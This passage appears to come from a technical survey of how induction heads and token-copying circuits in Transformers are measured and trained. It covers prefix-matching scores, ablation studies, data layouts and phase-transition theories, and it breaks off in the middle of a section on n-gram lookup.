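Under teacher forcing, the evaluation program supplies the correct preceding tokens before every prediction. In free generation, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes. For example, a model might copy the source "d b a c a e f g" by matching on one token and always using the later occurrence when that token appears twice. After "d b a", it writes e instead of c. In free generation, it then writes f and g and stops, producing "d b a e f g", which matches the source in only three of the eight positions. Under teacher forcing, the program replaces the wrong e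 with c, so the model predicts the remaining letters correctly and scores seven out of eight.

The model made one wrong choice in both cases. Scoring free generation position by position exaggerates this error, because every later letter has shifted. Edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other, is more informative here. It is two, for the missing c and a. The position of the first error is also useful to record, since it shows whether the model went wrong at an ambiguous token.

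Exact-copy accuracy is the same under teacher forcing and free generation if the program always picks the most probable token. Until the first error, the model's own output matches the correct copy, so the inputs are identical under both procedures, and a single error makes the copy inexact. If the program instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, the chance of an exact copy is the product of the teacher-forced probabilities of all the correct tokens.

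Copying *L* tokens takes *L* + 1 predictions, because the model must also predict the end marker. If a teacher-forced evaluation leaves out that marker, a model that would never stop can still get a perfect score on the source "a a a a". A free-generation script that cuts the output off after *L* tokens has the same flaw. It is better to set the generation limit well above *L* and record both whether the output matches the source up to the end of the shorter sequence and the output length minus the source length. For a source of 300 a's, outputs of 298 and 302 a's both fail as exact copies, but the length errors of −2 and +2 show that the first stopped early and the second late.

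### Three measures of retrieval

Exact copying tests the whole model, so researchers usually return to the repeated random sequence to find the components responsible. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) describes three measures for this sequence, two of which apply to single heads. Let the random block have *n* tokens, so that the whole input is $x_1, \ldots, x_{2n}$, and let $\alpha^h(i, j)$ be the attention weight from position *i* to position *j* in head *h*.

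The prefix-matching score is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed its earlier occurrence:

$$\text{PS}(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha^h\big(i,\; i-(n-1)\big)$$

TransformerLens, a software library for studying Transformers, uses blocks of 50 tokens. Aoyama and colleagues also used 50-token blocks, except in models whose context was too short for two of them.

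The logit contribution measures what the head writes. Let $z_i$ be the head's attention-weighted sum of values at position *i*, written as a row, and let *U* be the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into logits. The head's direct contribution is then

$$c_i = (z_i W_O)\, U$$

This vector has one number for every token in the vocabulary. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, so the measure first subtracts the average. It then discards negative values and compares the contribution to the correct token with the contributions to the other tokens in the sequence. For example, if the vocabulary is d, b, a and c, and the raw contributions are 1, 4, 1 and 6, subtracting the average of 3 leaves −2, 1, −2 and 3. The head raises c three times as much as b, and doesn't raise d or a. This calculation covers only the direct path from the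 head to the logits, so it misses the head's effects through later layers.

Associative-recall accuracy applies to the whole model. It is the share of tokens in the second copy that the model predicts correctly under teacher forcing. With $f(x_{<i})$ for the most probable token given everything before position *i*:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \mathbb{1}\{f(x_{<i}) = x_i\}$$

The first term of the sum scores the model's prediction of the first token of the second copy, before there is any sign that the block is repeating. Apart from lucky guesses, accuracy can therefore be at most (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 98% for a block of 50.

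A model can also improve without becoming more accurate. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the correct token could move from rank 50,257 to rank 2 while accuracy stayed at zero, so Aoyama and colleagues also recorded the correct token's average rank. In the training run they plotted, all the measures changed abruptly at about the same time, with accuracy slightly behind the rest. The two head measures correlated strongly, so the researchers reported mainly the prefix-matching score. In some of their artificial languages, however, the measures gave different results. Where each token was independent of the one before it, no induction head formed according to the prefix-matching score, but other measures showed partial induction-like behaviour.

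### A prefix-matching score by hand

In this example, the block d b a c is repeated once. The table shows a hypothetical head's attention from each position in the second copy, with the entries that count toward the score in bold.

| From | 1 (d) | 2 (b) | 3 (a) | 4 (c) | 5 (d) | 6 (b) | 7 (a) | 8 (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (d) | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | | | |
| 6 (b) | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
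| 7 (a) | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | |
| 8 (c) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.20** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The score is (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.70 + 0.20)/4 = 0.575. Much of the attention in the last row goes to the start of the sequence, which is common when a head has no good match.

The head's score depends on the definition used. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, left out the last token of the block, whose successor lies in the second copy. This gives the head a score of (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.70)/3 = 0.70.

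Researchers commonly count a head as an induction head if its score is above 0.3, but that cutoff doesn't follow from the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues note that the measurements form a continuum, although some heads stand far above chance. The chance level depends on the length of the block. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.16 on the four-letter block above and about 0.014 on a block of 50. Chen and colleagues used blocks of 8 to 20 tokens, for which even attention gives between 0.03 and 0.09. They put the noise level early in training at about 0.1 and the level of a fully formed head at 0.4 to 0.5. At the end of one of their training intervals, the induction-head score in a model with 70 million parameters was 0.304, which is above a threshold of 0.3 but below one of 0.31.

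Taking a fixed number of top-scoring heads, such as five, avoids the threshold but is no less arbitrary, because it selects five heads whether the model has no induction heads or thirty. The safest approach is to publish the scores of all heads, state the block length and the score a head would get by attending evenly, and check that the conclusion holds at thresholds such as 0.2 and 0.4.

### Does the head follow tokens or positions?

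Calculating the score at several block lengths helps identify heads that always attend *n* − 1 places back. Such a head can also pass the random-block test, but it scores well at only one block length.

The conflict items from the previous section give a sharper test, because the experimenter can read the head's attention directly. In "d b a c e f # c e", a head that matches tokens attends to position 6, while one that counts or uses a fixed distance attends to position 3. Adding two filler tokens after the separator moves the final e to position 11 and the positional target to position 5, but the matching target stays at position 6. This comparison does not distinguish counting from a fixed distance; that requires sources of different lengths.

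Friedman and colleagues moved content and position independently without building special inputs. For each token of a response, they worked out which input position the model should copy from next. They took the head's query at that point and compared it with keys from other test examples, of two kinds. Some keys came after the same preceding tokens as the query but stood at the wrong position. Others stood at the right position but came after different tokens. The measure is the difference between the average scores:

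$$\Delta = \text{score(content matches, position wrong)} - \text{score(position right, content differs)}$$

These are raw query-key products, before the softmax. Attention weights would be harder to compare because each weight also depends on the other keys in its sequence.

A positive Δ means the head responds more to content. Friedman and colleagues trained models on data with four levels of repetition and averaged Δ over the heads in the final layer. In the models trained on less repetitive data, Δ was positive once at least three preceding tokens matched. One model, trained on moderately repetitive data, gave higher scores to the right position even at the longest match they tested. It also generalized best to data with other levels of repetition, which fits the idea that positional alignment helps when tokens repeat. However, the evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not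 disable the heads.

Δ has two limitations. Averaging it across heads can cancel a strongly positional head against a strongly content-based one, so heads are better reported separately. Δ is also near zero whether a head responds strongly to both content and position or to neither. Adding keys that match in neither respect would distinguish these cases. If those keys score 0, a head that gives 6 to both the content-matching and position-matching keys uses both kinds of information, while a head that gives 0 to both uses neither.

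### Heads that tell apart contexts made of the same tokens

Heads that match content differ in how much context they use. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, examined five induction heads in one layer of the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times, so the heads had several earlier occurrences of each token to attend to. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, another mostly to the first, and a third to all of them about equally.

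They then scrambled the phrase's tokens into three different orders, called contexts A, B and C, and presented each context three times in random order. A head that matches only the current token can't single out the matching context, because the token appears in all three. A head that always attends a fixed distance back also fails, because the matching context is sometimes one phrase back and sometimes several. Most of the five heads attended mainly to the successor in the matching context.

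The head that Saanum and Schulz show in detail spread its attention across contexts during the first three phrases, then settled on the matching one. They suggest the head adapts as the prompt goes on. Part of the delay is unavoidable, because a context has to occur once before a later phrase can match it. Matching on two or three tokens would explain much of the rest of the behaviour. The study covers one layer of one model and doesn't test whether the heads affect the output.

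A weakness of the standard prefix-matching score is that, on random blocks from a large vocabulary, it can be the same for heads that match one token and heads that match several. Only heads that match several tokens would help the model copy a source such as a b a c. A test with scrambled phrases distinguishes the two kinds.

### What ablation adds

Attention weights show where a head reads from, but not whether its output helps the prediction or whether the model could do without it. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads whose attention matches the prefix, as an induction head's does, but whose copying score is negative, so they lower the logit of the token they attend to.

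Ablation means disabling a component and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. The simplest version sets an attention head's output to zero. This removes the information the head carries, but also its average output, which later layers have adapted to during training, so it can make the head look more important than it is. Mean ablation instead replaces the head's output with its average over many prompts and positions, which keeps that average but removes information about the current input.

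Another choice is whether to let later heads change their attention in response to the ablation. In some of their ablations, Olsson and colleagues kept all attention patterns as they were in the intact model. In models without feed-forward networks, this isolates a head's contribution cleanly, because everything else is then linear. But it hides the contribution of previous-token heads, because the induction head still attends to the right place without the information those heads supply.

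Feed-forward networks make ablation harder to interpret. Removing a head may shift the input to a later network and disrupt neurons that never used the head's information. Two heads may also supply the same information, so removing just one has little effect.

### Redundant heads

The second problem can be large, as Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, found in GPT-2 and several other open models. Each prompt consisted of a start token, 128 random tokens and an exact copy of them. Wang measured the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token, and defined the induction gain as

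$$G = \text{average loss on the first block} - \text{average loss on the second block}$$

In the smallest GPT-2, the loss fell from 12.61 on the first block to 0.21 on the second, a gain of 12.40. Mean-ablating the five heads with the highest induction scores raised the loss on the second block to 7.65 and removed 60.8% of the gain.

Wang had also sorted the model's 144 heads into groups using only the weights, by calculating how closely each head's output aligns with what later heads read. One group of 30 contained all five induction heads. Ablating the whole group removed 94.7% of the gain, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of 30 heads spread over the same layers. The loss on the first block hardly changed, so the ablation stopped the copying rather than damaging the model in general.

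Ablating all 25 heads other than the five induction heads destroyed 72.9% of the gain. Ablating only the main previous-token head, one of the 25, destroyed 1.9%, and ablating only the other 24 destroyed 13.5%. The two parts apparently overlap enough that either can preserve most of the gain when the other is missing. Ablating only the previous-token head would therefore have wrongly suggested that copying in this model barely depends on information from the preceding token.

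| Model | Five top-scoring heads | Whole group (number of heads) | Random heads from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% (30) | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% (47) | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% (184) | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0% | 86.2% (25) | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% (443) | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 63.7% | 101.3% (32) | 63.5% |

The figures give the share of the induction gain that ablation destroyed, and each random set has as many heads as the group. A share above 100% means the second block became harder to predict than the first. In GPT-Neo, ablating random sets of 32 heads from outside the group also destroys most of the gain, so the group's 101.3% is not evidence that the group is special. Wang treats this model as a caveat. In GPT-2 large, the group contains a quarter of all heads, and ablating it also made ordinary text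 much harder to predict.

Ablating the five top-scoring heads in GPT-2 medium and large seems to have little effect. Wang attributes this to other heads compensating. Another possible explanation is that these models have many more than five induction heads and the ablation left most of them in place. One could test this by ablating the top 5, 10, 20 and so on by score, and checking when the gain drops sharply.

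The share of the gain that survives ablation does not measure how many tokens the model still copies correctly. Ablating the five heads of GPT-2 small leaves 39% of the gain, but the resulting loss of 7.65 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.0005 for the correct token, down from 0.81. In GPT-2 medium, the ablation that removes only 4.7% of the gain still lowers the typical probability from 0.82 to 0.54. Ablation results for copying should therefore include accuracy as well as loss.

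### What an attention score leaves out

Chen and colleagues also found a difference between attending and copying when they studied which training examples help an induction head form. They estimated each example's effect on two measures of the head. One was its direct contribution to the correct token's logit, and the other was its prefix-matching score, which measures attention but not copying. When they repeated the top-ranked examples during training, those chosen by the logit measure strengthened the head more than those chosen by the prefix-matching score. This suggests that the prefix-matching score doesn't capture everything that makes an induction head work.

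This finding concerns the selection of training data and does not mean that attention scores usually misidentify heads. In the same study, Chen and colleagues ablated one induction head in a model with 14 million parameters and recorded the drop in the correct token's logit. Across their training conditions, the models ranked in the same order by this drop as by prefix-matching score. The attention score is therefore convenient for tracking a head already known to copy, but it is not enough to establish that a new head copies.

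### Which measures to report together

A reasonable procedure goes from the output inwards:

1. Let the model generate freely and report exact-copy accuracy by source length, with stopping errors counted separately.
2. Run the same strings under teacher forcing and report per-token accuracy for ambiguous and unambiguous tokens.
3. Calculate the prefix-matching score and logit contribution of every head, on random blocks of several lengths.
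4. Test the high-scoring heads on inputs where content and position point to different tokens.
5. Ablate these heads one at a time, then in growing sets. Compare each set with random heads from the same layers, and check the loss on ordinary text.

The measures are most useful in combination:

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| High per-token accuracy, few exact copies | Rare errors spread over many strings. Check ambiguous tokens and the end of the copy first. |
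| High prefix-matching score, positive logit contribution, large effect of ablation | The heads retrieve the token and the model relies on them. Step 4 shows whether they use content or position. |
| High prefix-matching score, positive logit contribution, little effect of ablation | Other heads can do the same work. Ablate a larger set before calling the heads unimportant. |
| High prefix-matching score, negative logit contribution | The heads find the token but make it less likely. They are not induction heads. |
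| Accurate copying, no high prefix-matching scores | The model may align positions by counting, or spread the matching over many weak heads. |
| High prefix-matching scores, poor copying of repetitive strings | The heads may match too little context, or the model may lack a way to align positions. |
| Random heads have as large an effect as the chosen ones | The ablation causes general damage and reveals nothing about the chosen heads. |

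## Training a small model from scratch: which data produce induction heads

A small model that starts from random weights has no copying circuit, so its training data strongly influence which method it learns. If matching and position give the same answer on every training sequence, the model can reach 100% accuracy with either method, both on those sequences and on a held-out test set with the same layout. To tell which method the model learned, the experimenter has to test it on layouts that never occurred in training. It also helps to know beforehand which data favour which method.

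### How varied gaps weaken the positional shortcut

Kawata and colleagues worked this out mathematically for a retrieval task in which each training sequence has two triggers and two equal gaps of ℓ irrelevant tokens. The trigger is one of $N_{\text{trg}}$ special tokens, and the other tokens come from the rest of the vocabulary. Copying from the halfway point gives the right answer on every sequence, even when ℓ varies between sequences, but varying ℓ makes this shortcut weaker relative to matching.

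The model has one attention layer, and the vector at each position encodes the position, the token and the preceding token. All weights start at zero. Training consists of one large gradient step on the value matrix, then one on a merged query-key matrix. For a single gap, the query-key matrix is then roughly the sum of two parts:

- The positional part links the position of the second trigger, 2ℓ + 3, to the position of the answer, ℓ + 2.
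- The content part links each trigger to any position whose preceding token is that trigger, as an induction head does.

When the two parts disagree, the stronger one determines the output. With all weights at zero, the model attends equally to every position, so each position in a long sequence gets little attention and a small update. If a share $q_\ell$ of the sequences has gap ℓ, the positional link for that gap ends up with a strength of about $q_\ell/\ell$. Each gap needs its own link, because the model encodes every position separately. The content part is the same at every gap, so its contributions add up, but they are divided among the triggers. The strongest positional link therefore beats the content part when

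$$\max_\ell \frac{q_\ell}{\ell} \;>\; \frac{1}{N_{\text{trg}}} \sum_\ell \frac{q_\ell}{\ell}$$

Dividing both sides by the sum on the right leaves the max-sum ratio on the left:

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

Kawata and colleagues proved that this training procedure has two thresholds for *R*, both of order $1/N_{\text{trg}}$. The model answers correctly for any pair of gaps that fits into the context when *R* is below the lower threshold, and fails on some pairs when *R* is above the upper one. The theorem doesn't give the constants, so $R = 1/N_{\text{trg}}$ is only a rough boundary.

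If the gaps are uniform on 10 to 19, the shares $q_\ell$ cancel. The largest term is 1/10, the sum 1/10 + 1/11 + … + 1/19 is about 0.719, and *R* is about 0.14. Other cases work the same way:

| Gaps in the training data, all equally likely | Max-sum ratio |
|---|---|
| one gap only | 1 |
| 10 to 19 | 0.14 |
| 100 to 109 | 0.10 |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.13 |

A thousand gaps starting at 1 are hardly better than ten gaps starting at 10, because the shortest sequences give by far the strongest positional link. With ten gaps, *R* can't fall below 0.10, and the range from 100 to 109 nearly reaches that limit. However, long sequences take more compute, since the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the length. Kawata and colleagues showed that the distribution needing the least compute for $R = 1/N_{\text{trg}}$ makes each gap's probability proportional to its length, up to a gap of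 $N_{\text{trg}}$. For four triggers, the gaps 1, 2, 3 and 4 get probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the average squared gap is 10. A uniform distribution starting at 1 would have to extend to 31 for the same ratio, with an average squared gap of 336.

The theorem also holds for unlimited training data, so adding more sequences with the same gap would not make the model generalize. In an experiment with two triggers, a model trained only on gaps of 3 developed a strong link from position 9 to position 5. When the training gaps ranged from 3 to 8 (*R* of about 0.27), the content part dominated. Models that failed on unequal gaps often copied the token at the halfway point. Others copied the token at the answer's position in the shortest training sequences, wherever the second trigger was. Both errors became less common as the range of gaps widened.

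This analysis greatly simplifies training. A real model takes thousands of steps, and its previous-token head has to form alongside the induction head instead of coming with the input. Kawata and colleagues also trained an ordinary three-layer Transformer with AdamW, a standard optimiser. Wider ranges again favoured matching, but the transition was less sharp. They leave open which shortcuts arise under relative encodings such as RoPE. Under these encodings, one link can serve every pair of positions the same distance apart, so the max-sum ratio doesn't apply directly. In ordinary copying, varying the source length is the natural counterpart to varying the gap.

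### Repetition in text-like data

The distance between repetitions varies in ordinary text, so whether induction heads form depends more on how often and how consistently token pairs recur. Aoyama and colleagues measured frequency, the share of tokens that are a second A after an earlier pair A B, and reliability, the share of those cases in which B follows again. They trained 60 two-layer models on artificial text based on the pair statistics of web pages, using a different combination of frequency and reliability for each model.

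The combinations that produced induction heads lay on one side of a clear boundary. In the curve that Aoyama and colleagues fitted, the best head reaches a prefix-matching score of 0.5 when

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

Forming induction heads requires a reliability of about 0.37 at a frequency of 0.1, and about 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01. Reliability matters more than the number of repeated pairs. Heads formed at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not at a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, although 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases.

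The shape of the token distribution mattered only near the boundary between data that produce induction heads and data that don't. Aoyama and colleagues generated text from artificial languages with Zipf-shaped, uniform or bell-shaped token distributions. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only in the language that had a Zipf-shaped distribution, where each token influenced the next and tokens belonged to categories with similar continuations. When frequency and reliability were both 0.9, heads formed with all three shapes, as long as each token influenced the next. When both were 0.1, heads never formed.

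One possible reason for the advantage of Zipf-shaped data is that they contain many rare tokens, whose continuations are hard to memorise. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analysed the competition between memorised pairs and an induction circuit. Let $f_r$ be the share of rare tokens and $f_v$ the share of cases in which a common token has an unusual partner. Once the model has memorised the usual pairs, the gradient that builds the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction

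$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\, f_v$$

of what it would otherwise be. If both shares are 0.1, the fraction is 0.19. Repeating the relevant pair *b* times in the context multiplies the gradient by about *b*, as long as unrelated pairs greatly outnumber the relevant ones. Random copying data have no usual pairs to memorise, so this competition hardly arises.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of repetition in real pretraining text. They retrained four small models from the Pythia family after deleting or duplicating the examples that most influenced an induction head, which made up at most 10% of the data. Many of these examples were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and strings of meaningless characters. The head formed later when they were deleted and sooner when they were duplicated, while deleting or duplicating random examples had little effect. The final scores were similar in all cases.

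Copying a source of unique tokens lies far inside the favourable region, with a reliability of 1 and a frequency of about one half, but this does not guarantee that the model will learn matching. In Kawata and colleagues' task, the same answer also follows the trigger every time, yet a single gap produces the positional shortcut. Repetition makes matching useful to learn, but the layout determines whether the model can use position as an easier alternative.

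### A law for when the heads appear

For models trained on web text, Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size *B* (the number of sequences per update) and context size *C* (the number of tokens per sequence) predict when induction heads begin to form. The number of updates is

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

For a batch size of 16 and a context length of 1,024, the numerator is about 574,000 and the denominator about 205, which gives roughly 2,800 updates. Each update covers 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so induction heads begin to form after about 46 million tokens.

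Doubling the context size reduces the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by about 35% but increases the number of tokens by 30%, while doubling the batch size reduces updates by 23% and increases tokens by 55%. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986, and including model size didn't improve the prediction. No induction heads formed at context sizes of 16 tokens or fewer, probably because such short stretches of text contain too few repeated pairs.

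The law predicts when induction heads start to form, which can be long before they finish forming. For a batch of 1,024 and a context of 2,048, it predicts a start at about 0.8 billion tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) reports that in models of about a billion parameters, the induction circuit reached its final size after about 6 billion tokens on the Pile and 20 to 23 billion on DCLM, another large text collection.

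The constants should not be applied to copying tasks, because a longer context in web text contains more repeated pairs, whereas a longer source in a retrieval task mainly adds distractors. Aoyama and colleagues cite a study by Zucchet and colleagues (2025) in which longer contexts delayed learning on a retrieval task. Even in copying tasks, though, runs with different batch sizes should not be compared at the same step.

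### Uniform and imbalanced binary strings

A model is more likely to learn matching when the training layouts vary, and less likely when the sources are repetitive, because matching then gives wrong answers during training. Wen and colleagues trained small Transformers with four kinds of positional encoding on uniformly random binary strings of 1 to 100 tokens. The models copied new uniform strings perfectly but did poorly on imbalanced ones, in which one symbol can be much more common than the other.

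The formula for accidental repeats explains why a model can copy uniform strings by matching only a few tokens. In a string of 100 tokens, the expected number of repeated windows falls below one once the windows are 13 tokens long, so a model that matches about 13 tokens will rarely lose its place. When one symbol has a probability of 0.95, the same approximation gives a window length of about 85 tokens, nearly the whole string. A model trained on uniform strings never needs to match that many tokens or find its place in another way.

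Training on imbalanced strings fixed most of these copying errors. After enough training, the models copied imbalanced, uniform and recursive-flip strings almost perfectly. Only the recursive-flip strings were a new kind, because about one in seven of the imbalanced training strings gave both symbols equal probability and was therefore uniform. The improvement did not extend to sources longer than those in training.

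Wen and colleagues examined the attention of a two-layer RoPE model trained on imbalanced strings and concluded that it combined a positional method with context matching. Some first-layer attention went to the markers around the source, which can serve as fixed points to count from. Other attention followed a diagonal pattern, which they interpret as matching local context. On a string of 100 tokens that the model miscopied, the last layer attended to the correct token but also, at regular intervals, to wrong tokens nearby. They did not disable either pattern, so the evidence for the role of each is indirect.

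### Sudden learning and variation between runs

In many of these experiments, the loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then drops abruptly. Gonon and colleagues observed this in Gaussian match-and-copy, where random vectors replace tokens. In a two-layer model, the scores for previous-token and induction heads stayed near chance during the plateau, then rose close to 1 as the loss dropped. The previous-token head was in the first layer and the induction head in the second. The researchers varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and the context length up to 1,024 vectors. Poor settings delayed or prevented the drop, but every model that solved the task had high scores for both kinds of head. Several architectures without attention did much worse, even with 30 times as many training steps.

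Induction heads form in Gonon and colleagues' model even though its Gaussian vectors are independent of each other, so Aoyama and colleagues' finding that heads formed only if each token influenced the next does not apply to every training setup. Gonon and colleagues train their model only on the retrieved answer, which it can't predict without finding the match, whereas a language model trains on every token, and most tokens require no retrieval.

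A model can change internally while its loss stays flat. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer model to read 16 numbers, output the first, and then output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Because the correct attention pattern is known, they could measure the share of attention that went to the right positions. This share rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved.

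In this task, the slow step is learning where to attend. Multiplying the attention on the right positions by ten from the start of training shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. The plateau disappeared when the model started with the attention weights and embeddings from a finished run, but not when it started with the finished feed-forward network.

Gopalani and Hu found that early in the plateau, about 80% of the model's output tokens were identical to the next output token. A model in that state might score well on sources such as "a a a a" without having learned to copy, so these strings are a poor way to detect when copying begins.

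Exact-copy accuracy can make copying seem to improve more suddenly during training, because on long sources it stays near zero until per-token accuracy is very high. Plotting the loss and attention scores alongside exact-copy accuracy shows how much of a jump comes from the measure.

The timing also varies with the random seed, which sets the initial weights. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes. Their prompt listed the digits from 1 to 9, then repeated them up to 8, and the model had to predict the next 9. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, some runs never succeeded, and the others succeeded at very different times.

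A model could also answer 9 by counting, so accuracy on this prompt is weak evidence of retrieval. The attention patterns are stronger evidence. Around the time the model began to answer 9, some heads changed from nearly uniform attention to previous-token and copying patterns. Baherwani and colleagues also took a checkpoint from just before the change and replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with those from just after it, which recovered most of the improvement.

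Aoyama and colleagues found much less variation. They trained models with six combinations of batch and context size, using three seeds for each, and the heads began to form at nearly the same point every time. But the two studies measure different events. A head's score can start to rise at a predictable time, while when a particular answer becomes the most probable may depend on many other details of the run.

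Even if the timing is stable, the circuit may form in different layers. In a three-layer model with one head per layer, it can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues found that the initial weights determined which of these circuits formed, with sharp boundaries between some of the outcomes. Large initial weights in a circuit weren't always the reason it formed. Sometimes large weights in another circuit helped it by suppressing the third. Comparing the layer 2 head across seeds can therefore mean comparing heads with different functions.

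### Phase-transition theories

In physics, a phase transition is a change in the state a system settles into as a quantity such as temperature passes a critical value. In a first-order transition the state jumps, while in a second-order transition it changes continuously, starting at the critical point. Several recent theories apply this idea to attention, with the amount of training data in place of temperature.

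In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (2024), Cui, Behrens and colleagues studied a single attention layer trained on a target that mixes tokens partly by position and partly by content. The training loss has two low points, one for positional attention and one for content-based attention. The positional solution can have the lower loss when there are few examples relative to the size of the token vectors, but the content-based solution does when there are more.

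This result is compatible with Kawata and colleagues' finding that more data of the same kind don't help, because the tasks differ. Position explains the whole target in the trigger task with equal gaps but only part of it in Cui and colleagues' model, where additional examples reveal the part that position doesn't explain. Cui and colleagues also calculate which solution has the lowest loss, but training does not always reach it.

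*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses the first half of the induction circuit, the previous-token head. The paper studies a one-layer model that has to output the preceding token at each position. It describes the model's attention as a mixture of two patterns, one that attends to all tokens equally and one that attends only to the preceding token. With softmax attention, the best solution jumps from the first pattern to the second at a critical number of training sequences, which grows roughly as $L \ln^2 L$ for source length *L*. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, a second-order transition first produces equal attention to all tokens, and the previous-token pattern then develops gradually. Models trained with Adam agreed closely with these predictions.

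Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition gives no advance warning, but they compare models trained to completion on data sets of different sizes. Gopalani and Hu follow a single run and measured gradual progress during the plateau. The loss then dropped suddenly, even with the linear attention used in their main experiments. A sharp transition as the amount of data increases therefore doesn't rule out useful warning signs within a run.

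The theory from Gonon and colleagues concerns a later stage, in which attention concentrates on the correct match. They fix a perfect previous-token head and train only the merged query-key matrix *W*. The margin is the amount by which the correct match outscores a distractor:

$$\text{margin} = (e_{\text{match}} - e_{\text{distractor}})^\top\, W\, e_{\text{query}}$$

If training drives the loss to zero and some technical conditions hold, *W* keeps growing in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Its direction approaches the one that maximizes the smallest margin for a matrix of a given size. The softmax then puts nearly all its weight on the correct match. In some runs, the direction had not fully reached this limit when training ended. The theory explains why matching becomes so selective, but Gonon and colleagues leave the sudden drop in deeper models as an open question.

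None of these theories covers a complete two-layer Transformer learning to copy discrete tokens. They are more useful for suggesting what to vary in an experiment than for predicting the training step at which a particular model will succeed.

### Choosing data, size, seeds and checkpoints

To teach a model matching, the generator should vary the source length and the amount of filler after the separator, and draw new tokens for every sequence. Short sources should not dominate, since they may give positional rules the strongest signal. If the model also has to copy repetitive strings, the training data should include some, such as imbalanced ones. At least one layout should appear only in the test set.

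Two layers are enough for the standard induction circuit. Aoyama and colleagues' main model had two layers, eight heads per layer and 50 million parameters, but about 39 million of those encode a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a copying model with a 32-token vocabulary can be far smaller. Training a one-layer model on the same data is a useful check, because an ordinary single layer can't form the induction circuit unless it is extremely wide. If the one-layer model copies well, the data probably allow a shortcut.

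Three seeds may be enough to estimate when an induction head appears, but not how reliably one forms. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 63%, and ten out of ten with one as high as 26%. Failed runs belong in the results, along with their training lengths, because a run stopped during the plateau looks the same as one that would never have succeeded.

Checkpoints should be densest early in training. Aoyama and colleagues saved their models at 250,000 and 500,000 tokens, then every million tokens up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion. This schedule produces only 30 checkpoints, but those nearest the predicted 46 million tokens are at 40 and 50 million, which may be too far apart to show which head forms first. One solution that needs little compute is to train once to find the drop in loss, then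 repeat the run with the same seed and save the model every few steps around that point.

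## Testing on repeated tokens: where matching by content fails

A model that copies by matching tokens can continue from the wrong place when the same stretch of tokens occurs twice in the source. The more tokens the model matches, the longer the repeated stretch must be to cause this error.

### Looking up the last n tokens

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, gave copying by content a precise form:

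1. For each source token after the first *n*, store the *n* tokens before it as a key and the token itself as the value.
2. Write the first *n* tokens of the copy by position, counting from the start of the source and from the separator.
3. From then on, find the key that equals the last *n* tokens written, and output its value.

With *n* = 1, the third step is the induction circuit. With *n* = 2 and the source d b a c a e, the stored pairs are "d b" → a, "b a" → c, "a c" → a and "c a" → e. After writing "d b a", the procedure looks up "b a" and finds c. Looking up only "a" would find both c and e, because a occurs twice.

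Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer Transformer can carry out this procedure. In the first layer, one head averages the vectors of the last *t* tokens, and another averages the last *t* + 1. Writing $h_t(i)$ for the average of the last *t* tokens at position *i*, the token *t* places back is

$$x_{i-t} = (t+1)\,h_{t+1}(i) - t\,h_t(i)$$

If one attention head averages the last three tokens and another averages the last two, three times the first average minus twice the second gives the token two places back. With enough such heads, the first layer can put the last *n* tokens into every position. The second layer compares the current *n* tokens with every stored key. A perfect match scores *n* and anything else scores lower, so scaling up the scores makes the softmax put nearly all its weight on the match.

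For sources of up to $V^n$ tokens from a vocabulary of *V*, the theorem bounds the error:

$$P(\text{wrong copy}) < P(\text{some } n\text{-token window repeats})$$

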